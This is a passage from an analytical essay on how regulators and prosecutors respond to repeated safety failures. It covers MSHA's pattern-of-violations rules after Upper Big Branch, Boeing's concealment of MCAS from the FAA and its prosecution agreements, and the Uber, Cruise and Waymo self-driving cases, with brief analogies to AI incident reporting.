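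MSHA issued new screening criteria in September 2010 and still uses the same numbers. ISHN's *MSHA puts 13 mines on notice for potential pattern of violations* reports that Upper Big Branch met the criteria in the first screening under the reformed process, months after the explosion. The count may have included citations issued after the explosion, so this doesn't prove that the new criteria would have flagged the mine beforehand.

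### The criminal cases

Federal prosecutors could investigate Massey without a pattern finding. Alpha Natural Resources, another coal company, bought Massey in June 2011 and signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $209 million that December. Alpha agreed to pay $46.5 million to the families of the dead and to two injured survivors, to spend at least $80 million on mine safety and $48 million on safety research, and to pay about $35 million in civil penalties. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge the company over the explosion, though they could still charge individuals.

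By then a jury had convicted the mine's former security director of lying to federal investigators and ordering the destruction of evidence. In 2012 a former superintendent pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct MSHA's inspections. In November 2014 a grand jury indicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion. He was charged with conspiring to violate safety standards and obstruct inspectors, and with misleading investors and regulators about Massey's safety record. He was not charged with causing the explosion or the deaths.

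In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the felonies. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

The record of violations was important evidence that Blankenship had acted willfully. MSHA had found more than 500 violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009 alone, and he received daily reports listing citations. A senior safety official at Massey had also warned him about the risks. Prosecutors argued that he knew violations would continue without more staff and time for safety work, and that he preferred to pay the fines. The appeals court accepted that a long history of violations and warnings could help prove willfulness.

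Under section 104(e), a contested citation counted for nothing until the appeal was over. It could still matter in the criminal trial, where the main question was what Blankenship knew and did about the violations. A chief executive who knows of a citation under appeal knows that an inspector considers the mine dangerous, and he can act on that without waiting for a judge. The jury also did not need to decide how many citations make a pattern. But the verdict came more than five years after the explosion, whereas a pattern notice is supposed to get miners out of danger before an accident.

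### Counting citations before the appeals are over

MSHA removed both of its own restrictions, effective 25 March 2013. It now counts citations as soon as inspectors issue them and no longer has to send a warning first.

The backlog of appeals was the main argument for counting citations immediately. Operators were contesting just over 4,000 citations and orders at the end of 2005, and close to 59,000 by the time of the 2013 rule. MSHA noted that contests of serious violations had increased greatly after it revised its civil penalties in 2007. The average time from contest to decision rose from 214 days in 2005 to 601 days in 2011. By the time a citation became final, conditions in the mine could be completely different.

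Mine operators objected that they could now lose production because of accusations that no judge had examined. The National Law Review supported the industry's case by reporting that about 30% of serious findings are dismissed or modified when operators contest them. This is a real drawback, though the figure includes findings that were reduced rather than dismissed, and it doesn't show how many mines would wrongly cross the threshold. MSHA answered that an operator can challenge a withdrawal order and the pattern finding behind it, and may get a hearing within days. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears these appeals, held in 2014 that the rule was valid on its face. Mining companies also sued in federal court in Ohio, where JD Supra reported in 2016 that a judge had paused the case for settlement talks.

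MSHA has the better argument as long as the sanction is a temporary closure that a judge can quickly reverse. Convicting a company based on unproven citations would be much harder to justify.

The rule was still in force on 7 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Pattern criteria*, despite the current administration's deregulation of mining. MSHA published several final rules that June, but those described in J. J. Keller's *MSHA finalizes several deregulatory actions* (2026) deal with matters such as conveyor belts and blacksmith shops.

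### Staying below the line

The old warning letters gave operators a reason to improve just long enough to pass inspection. Of the 65 warned mines that MSHA monitored, 61 passed the first inspection, either by cutting their rate of serious violations by 30% or by reaching the national average. The auditors found that the share passing fell from 94% at the first inspection to 85% by the third. MSHA calculated that 13 of the 62 warned operators deteriorated enough within about two years to warrant a second letter. Operators could also gain time by submitting a corrective plan, since MSHA then had 90 days to finish its inspection instead of 60. One plan was a single page with a few bullet points, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried out their plans.

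Abolishing the letters removed the grace period, but operators can still use an MSHA online tool, updated monthly, to check which of the pattern criteria their mine meets. Publishing the criteria is fair to operators, who should be able to know when they face closure. But it also lets a cynical operator work out how many more violations it can commit this year without meeting them.

An operator can also affect the count by what it reports. Two former Massey mines, Randolph and Justice No. 1, received no warning in the November 2010 screening. MSHA then audited their injury records and found 24 injuries that the mines had not reported or had reported inaccurately, which together had led to 1,125 lost workdays. It issued the warnings in August 2011, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice*. Mines at least have regular inspections, while a count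 of AI incidents would depend much more on what companies chose or were required to report.

A sale can also clear a mine's record, because MSHA considers only the current operator's violations if the change of ownership is genuine. This is reasonable for a buyer who intends to fix the mine, but officials must work out whether the people in charge have really changed. AI companies could create the same problem by moving a product to a new subsidiary or releasing the same model under another name.

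### Whether violations fell

Mining deaths fell from 273 in 1977 to 37 in 2011, but MSHA did not successfully use its pattern-of-violations power in the first 32 of those years, so the power can hardly explain most of the fall. The rule uses citations to find dangerous mines, but MSHA acknowledged in 2013 that its data showed no direct statistical correlation between citations and injuries.

The share of violations that inspectors classed as serious fell from about 32% in 2011 to 21% in 2018, according to the Department of Labor. MSHA's *Information Alert* reports a share of 18.8% between October 2024 and March 2025. Mines may have become safer, but inspectors may also have changed how they classified violations. MSHA also introduced other enforcement measures after Upper Big Branch, and there is no group of similar mines outside the rule for comparison.

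In January 2025 the Department of Labor said its screenings had also led to improvements at mines that didn't meet the criteria. It cited a 15% fall in serious violations over two years at the 200 mines with the most such violations. Again there was no comparison group. If the department picked those mines because of an unusually bad period, many would probably have improved anyway.

The quotas that MSHA set in 2009 accidentally allowed a better comparison, because some mines met the criteria but received no warning. The auditors could follow eight of these mines, and only three passed the improvement test after one inspection, compared with 94% of the warned mines. This suggests that the warnings changed behaviour, at least for a while. But eight mines is a very small group, and managers had not chosen at random which mines to leave out.

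MSHA issued no pattern notices between September 2014 and December 2022, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *MSHA Sees Spike in Pattern of Violations Offenders*. In 2019 MSHA's leadership cited the lack of qualifying mines as evidence that operators had become more proactive, but it could equally mean that operators had learned to stay below the thresholds. In 2024 one West Virginia mine met the criteria, but MSHA decided that a notice was not warranted because of mitigating circumstances, as Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Completes Year-Long Mine Safety and Health Review* (2024) reports.

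A Morton Salt mine in Louisiana received a pattern-of-violations notice in December 2022 for loose ground overhead. Atalco's Gramercy operation, also in Louisiana, received one in July 2023 for leaks of hazardous chemicals. By January 2025, MSHA had issued 96 withdrawal orders to Morton Salt and 106 to Atalco. Each order kept miners away from a hazard until the operator fixed it, but both notices were still in force at that point, and a recent inspection at Gramercy had found another 24 serious violations.

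## Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes

A mine needs at least 50 serious violations to meet the Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA) criteria for a pattern of violations. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed only one crash of a Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018, to forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software. It could do so because every 737 MAX had the same software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

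### How one bad sensor reading could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and their size and position changed how the plane handled. In one tight, fast turn that pilots fly only to certify an aircraft, the nose tended to rise. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

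MCAS activated when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one. A failure could unfold like this:

1. The sensor breaks and reports a steep angle while the plane is flying normally.
2. MCAS has no second reading to check against, so it moves the stabiliser and the nose drops.
3. The pilots bring the nose back up.
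4. The sensor still reports a steep angle, so MCAS pushes the nose down again.

MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first plane that crashed, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, which covers a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing's safety analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic, so its engineers let MCAS rely on one sensor with no backup.

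Boeing and the FAA relied on the pilots as the backup, expecting them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a standard procedure. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but told the committee it could find no record of having shared it with the FAA.

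### What Boeing told the FAA

In the original design, MCAS could activate only in that fast turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the speed range down to 0.2 times the speed of sound, which covers take-off and landing. Both planes crashed within 15 minutes of take-off.

Two groups at the FAA needed to know about the change: the one that decided whether the plane was airworthy and the one that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing told only the first, according to the facts it admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). The watchdog's findings are less favourable to Boeing. Courthouse News reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but certification engineers said they did not.

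If the FAA required only "Level B" training, a pilot who already flew the older 737 could qualify for the MAX in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" training required sessions in a full-flight simulator, which would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, believing that MCAS activated only during the fast turn.

Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had helped to give the group that description in 2015, before the design changed. On 15 November 2016 he was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Until that day he had not known that the information he passed on was out of date. The crime began afterwards, when both men knew that the FAA was relying on a false description and kept quiet to protect the Level B decision.

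The chief technical pilot did not mention the change when an FAA employee asked him about the simulator flight. A week after the flight, he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report because it operated "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials also left it out.

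### The forecast after the first crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's training group learned only after the crash that MCAS could activate at low speed. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA had handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing during certification, and FAA engineers did not review the system in detail until after the crash.

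On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down. The order did not mention MCAS, although Boeing told airlines about the system within days. On 3 December the FAA finished an analysis of the risk if pilots had this guidance but Boeing never fixed the software. It predicted 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's lifetime, according to The Columbian. The analysis assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House committee's staff gave the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) put it at about 45.

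The expected number of crashes is roughly the number of flights, multiplied by the chance that the sensor fails on a flight and by the chance that the crew does not recover. One crash was enough to show that neither chance was negligible, and the number of flights would run into the millions. After a hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower, engineers had to inspect the other towers to find out whether their hooks were worn, but no inspection was needed to know that the other MAX aircraft had the MCAS fault. The 400 delivery robots that cannot see against a low sun also share a fault. The first broken hip is a single incident, but more are likely if nobody changes the software or the routes.

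Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later called the forecast level of risk unacceptable, but the forecast covered decades of flying by a fleet more than ten times the size of the one in service. The FAA used such analyses to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix a fault, and it expected this fix by July 2019. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one for every 9,400 years that a single aircraft is in service. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 aircraft, so on those figures the chance of another crash in the 14 weeks after the analysis was only about 1%.

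Another plane did crash in those 14 weeks, so the inputs were probably too optimistic. The figure for crews may well have been one of them. If one crew in ten failed to recover, the same calculation would give 154 crashes instead of 15. The FAA had no data on how ordinary crews coped with repeated MCAS activations, and apparently did not know about Boeing's 2012 simulator test. An independent review later criticised the method for using subjective judgements in place of data, The Columbian reported.

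On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, briefed two members of Congress, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". This was true in that no 737 MAX had crashed before, but ten weeks earlier the agency's own analysts had predicted a series of crashes. Bahrami later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he was not familiar with the details of their work.

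Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Two days later the FAA completed another risk analysis, which it says supported its decision to ground the MAX on 13 March.

### The 2021 agreement

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group, and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution for three years. Two employees had each known the essential facts and had acted partly for Boeing's benefit, so prosecutors could attribute their conduct and knowledge to the company under respondeat superior, without a theory of collective knowledge.

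Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion: a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines whose planes were grounded, and $500 million for the families of the dead. The Justice Department did not require an independent monitor. It reasoned in part that the misconduct was "neither pervasive across the organization" nor the work of many employees, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that others at Boeing had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change to MCAS.

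This is a fair description of who lied, at least on the facts Boeing admitted, but it understates the danger, because the two pilots' silence affected the manuals and training of every US airline that flew the plane.

The Justice Department also listed Boeing's record: a 1989 conviction over confidential military documents, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud, and a 2015 civil settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. None of these added to Boeing's culpability score under the sentencing guidelines, which came to 5. The department set the penalty at the bottom of the resulting range.

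### Breach, a rejected plea and dismissal

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A lawyer for the victims' families, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May 2024 the department formally found Boeing in breach on a different ground, that it had failed to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations", according to the department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

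The panel blowout was unrelated to MCAS and was not a fraud. It may well have led prosecutors to examine Boeing's compliance more closely, but the breach they found did not depend on the blowout.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and serve probation. Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. The department signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025 instead of going to trial, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported. This was at least the third agreement since 2006 that spared Boeing prosecution, even though the Justice Manual discourages successive agreements.

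Some of the families objected that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was below the possible maximum, and that nobody independent would monitor the company. They also feared that the department could never refile the charge, because the time limit had passed.

The department replied that the deal secured the maximum fine allowed by statute and avoided the risk of acquittal at trial. A jury had already acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots, and Boeing might dispute the finding of breach. Prosecutors also said that the families of 110 victims either supported a resolution before trial or did not oppose the agreement, according to another report in Fortune (2025).

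O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but rejected much of the department's reasoning. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission covering every element of the crime, and Boeing had agreed to let the department decide the question of breach. The pilot's acquittal did not trouble him either, since the pilot's main defence had been that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, and O'Connor thought the charge against Boeing was aimed at that same culture. His reading of the charge is hard to reconcile with the department's view in 2021 that two pilots had acted without help from senior management, but he seems right that the risk of acquittal was small.

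He also agreed with the families that the deal did not provide the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But under the case law he had to grant the request unless prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for instance by taking a bribe, and he found none.

The families asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to set aside both agreements and reverse the dismissal. Three judges refused in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). A lower court had found that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting the families before making the 2021 agreement, but the judges held that the challenge to that agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already freed the department from it. They also held that they had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. They rejected the families' fear that time limits would block the charge from being refiled,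 saying the department can refile it if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

The families asked the full court to reconsider, objecting to what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court declined in May, leaving the dismissal in place (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

### What the second crash changed

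The second crash did not affect Boeing's guilt, because the charged conspiracy ran from November 2016 to December 2018 and ended about three months before the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Most of the deception came before either crash, and Boeing would have been guilty even if both planes had landed safely. The deception continued after the first crash, when the second technical pilot, by then promoted to chief, told the FAA he had not known about the change to MCAS and caused Boeing to give the agency a misleading presentation.

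The second crash also did not affect the criminal penalty, which the department based on the $243.6 million that Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. But it had a large effect on the rest of the $2.51 billion total, because the FAA grounded the MAX only after that crash, and 70% of the total was compensation to airlines for the grounding.

It is harder to say whether Boeing would have faced charges after one crash. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (Levin, 2021) reports that the department, in announcing the 2021 agreement, said the two crashes had "exposed" the deception. The FAA's training group had already learned from the first crash that its information about MCAS was wrong, and the incriminating messages were two years old by then. That was probably enough to support a charge. The second crash led to the grounding and an 18-month congressional investigation,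 and after that prosecutors would have found it much harder to close the case quietly.

The families' legal position also rested partly on the second crash. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that relatives of people killed in either crash were victims of the conspiracy, because it had "directly and proximately harmed" them. The link between the conspiracy and the deaths is easier to see for Lion Air, because by the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA knew how MCAS worked and pilots had at least been told that it existed. The relatives' best answer is that an honest account in 2016 could have led to better training long before either flight.

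The second crash raises a different question, about Boeing's conduct in the 19 weeks between the two crashes, which the charge hardly covered. Boeing knew that MCAS could activate wrongly and was redesigning it. In late November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks and that the only thing worse than a tragedy like Lion Air would be another one. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's. It delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same software before the second crash.

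A prosecutor could call that recklessness, since Boeing knew of a deadly risk and kept delivering planes that had it. But the FAA had made the same forecast and still allowed the planes to fly. Boeing could argue that it had warned pilots, was working on a fix and had reasonably relied on the regulator's judgement.

The 2012 simulator test would be the best evidence against that defence, because it cast doubt on the assumption about pilots that Boeing and the FAA both relied on, and only Boeing seems to have known of the test. But a prosecutor would need to find someone who, after the first crash, knew of the test and understood its importance. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer until March 2017, told the House committee that he first learned of it in 2020, while preparing for his interview.

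## Self-driving cars at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Prosecutors charged Boeing after two crashes but never charged Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first person killed in a collision with an automated test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk.

### Tempe, 2018

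The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between that and an unknown object, and later classified her as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

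The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to guard against false alarms. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Emergency braking therefore depended on Vasquez, who looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming the TV show *The Voice*, though her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

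The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote in a letter of 4 March that "there is no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

The case then went back to local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, and said a collision had been bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an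 autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

For most felonies, Arizona law is closer to the Model Penal Code than to respondeat superior, so Vasquez's guilt did not automatically make Uber guilty. The case against Uber would have depended on what its directors or senior managers knew about the danger.

### Whether the crash was a one-off

Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg. None of these recorded incidents resembled that crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it while it was stopped. In one of the remaining two, Uber's car struck a bent post in a cycle lane, and in the other it hit a parked car after the employee steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

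Five days before Uber's fatal 2018 crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at the company, emailed the head of its self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, he warned that the software was dangerous, that the backup drivers were not properly trained, and that Uber kept some of them on despite repeated mistakes. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that he wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February 2018 and that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

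Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, while the 37 incidents in Uber's records average about two a month. The difference may partly arise because the records cover only incidents in autonomous mode. Miller blamed the backup drivers as well as the technology, so he may have included damage that happened while they were driving.

The history of the backup drivers is more damaging to Uber than either count. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking its ban on using phones in the car. This was a firing offence under company policy, but Uber fired only nine and retrained the rest. There were probably more violations, because managers seldom checked the driver-facing video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. In autumn 2017 Uber also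 removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars.

The death was a single event, but the behaviour that the NTSB identified as its probable cause was repeated. Uber also had notice of the software's weakness. Its drivers regularly saw people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this.

A prosecutor could have argued that the unit's leaders knew drivers used their phones, left them alone in the cars anyway, and relied on them to make up for software that was not designed to account for jaywalkers. Uber could have answered that it had trained Vasquez and banned phones, that Miller had sent his warning only five days before the crash, and that, as the NTSB found, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. A jury might well have accepted that answer. But Polk's conclusion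 that there was "no basis" for criminal liability seems too strong on the evidence now available. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, although Miller's email had been public since December 2018.

By the time Uber resumed testing that month, it had put a second employee back in each car and begun monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It had also changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These precautions took nine months and may also have been practicable before the crash.

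### The report that Cruise filed

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise only over what it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out the facts Cruise admitted. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a technical fault kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a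 report that left out the dragging, although the report was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account when it filed another report ten days after the crash.

In November 2024 Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors gave it credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and making sure that the employees responsible no longer worked there. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty three times as large, $1.5 million, for the incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A month after the agreement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

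### Why concealment is easier to charge than the event

To charge Cruise over the dragging itself, a prosecutor would have needed to identify the person whose decision led to it and prove that this person was reckless or criminally negligent. That person might have been an engineer who programmed the car to pull over after a collision, perhaps months earlier and without thinking of someone trapped underneath. The defence would have pointed out that another driver caused the original collision. State law mostly governs injuries on city streets, so federal prosecutors had few charges to choose from.

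The false report avoided nearly all of these difficulties. Cruise had a legal duty to describe what happened, people had written the description, and the company's own video proved it incomplete. Prosecutors had to show an intent to obstruct or influence the investigation, but not that anyone had designed the car carelessly or that the omission had hurt anybody. Cruise could have argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would not have handed over the video. The second report weakened that argument because it repeated the omission, and Cruise was unlikely to have overlooked the most serious part of the crash for ten days.

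Federal prosecutors have based other cases on concealment too. They charged Boeing over what it had told the Federal Aviation Administration, and in 2014 they charged Toyota with defrauding consumers through misleading statements about two faults that caused unintended acceleration. Uber has also made a deal with federal prosecutors, over a data breach rather than Herzberg's death. In the agreement, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, the company admitted hiding the breach from the Federal Trade Commission.

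The practice gives companies a good reason to be honest with regulators right after an incident. But a company that truthfully reports every injury may face little risk of prosecution, no matter how dangerous its cars are.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company answerable for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives itself, and requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge inside. Under section 24, these companies commit a crime if they give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, including in applications for permission, or withhold such information when they have to provide it. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Each company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for its information, who can also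 be guilty of the offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, though a company can only be fined.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured. The information that the company falsified or left out must have concerned a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then happened. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which designed the scheme, did not want prosecutors to have to prove that an honest report would have prevented the injury, because it would often be impossible to know what the regulator would have done.

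Neither offence requires a pattern. One false statement is enough for the aggravated offence in section 25 if an injury follows it. If Cruise had filed its report under the British law, it would probably have faced only the basic offence, because the woman's injury came before the omission. But if a second Cruise car had dragged another pedestrian a month later, the same omission could have supported the aggravated charge. A deception like Boeing's, which began before either crash, fits section 25 more easily.

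Since 2000, a similar provision in American law has allowed up to 15 years in prison for lying to NHTSA with the specific intent to mislead it about safety defects that have caused death or serious injury. In Cruise's case, prosecutors used the general law against falsifying records, which does not require proof of a defect.

In 2025 the British government planned to have the full scheme in operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, the Act can serve as a model for drafting the offence, but there is no evidence of how well the offence works.

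### How the US regulator counts failures

Unlike the aviation regulator, which approves aircraft designs, NHTSA does not approve a car's design before it goes on sale. It can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Congress did not say how many failures amount to a defect, so the D.C. Circuit had to consider the question in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about wheels that broke on the company's pickup trucks. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks.

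The court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. This number includes failures from abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not from ordinary age and wear. It must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the parts sold. Whether it is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. A few steering column failures could be enough, for example, when the same number of radio failures would not be.

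The court allowed the government to prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without explaining why the part fails. This is the most useful part of the ruling for AI, because engineers can often show that a driving system makes a particular mistake long before they can say why. Under this test, a regulator would not have to wait for the explanation.

But the court was thinking about parts that break one at a time, where the number of failures helps to estimate how many of the other parts are faulty. If cars share a software fault, as the 737 MAX fleet did, the number of incidents mainly reflects how often the cars meet the situation that triggers it. A low count may show only that the situation is rare or that few people are watching for it.

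### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the clearest recent application of the test. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near students who were getting off. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

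By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's total had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), so the two districts had documented at least 29. Austin could count its violations because its buses have cameras, and a district without them would have missed most of the violations.

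On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said it had updated the software on all of the affected cars by 17 November. Because Waymo issued the recall voluntarily, NHTSA did not have to prove that there were a significant number of failures, though it probably could have, since the cars repeatedly broke a basic rule that protects children.

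Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right. When a Waymo passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, five human drivers passed it too. But those drivers were largely unconnected to one another, while Waymo's cars run the same software.

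That incident also shows how difficult it is to decide which failures belong together. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a bystander, this would have looked like the same failure as in the autumn, and under the *General Motors* test it could count as another one. But a prosecutor trying to prove what Waymo's managers knew about a software fault would have to treat it separately, because this time the immediate cause was a person's mistake.

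On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents", though the total is not public. Most of the incidents it identified happened after the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because Waymo finished the update only about three months into the school year and the agency kept collecting reports for much longer afterwards. The cars could have committed fewer violations per bus they met and still have committed most of their violations after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but the police don't see every violation, and schools were closed for part of that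 time.

NHTSA can open an investigation after a single incident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation based on that crash alone. It would need a significant number of failures only to establish a defect under the *General Motors* test.

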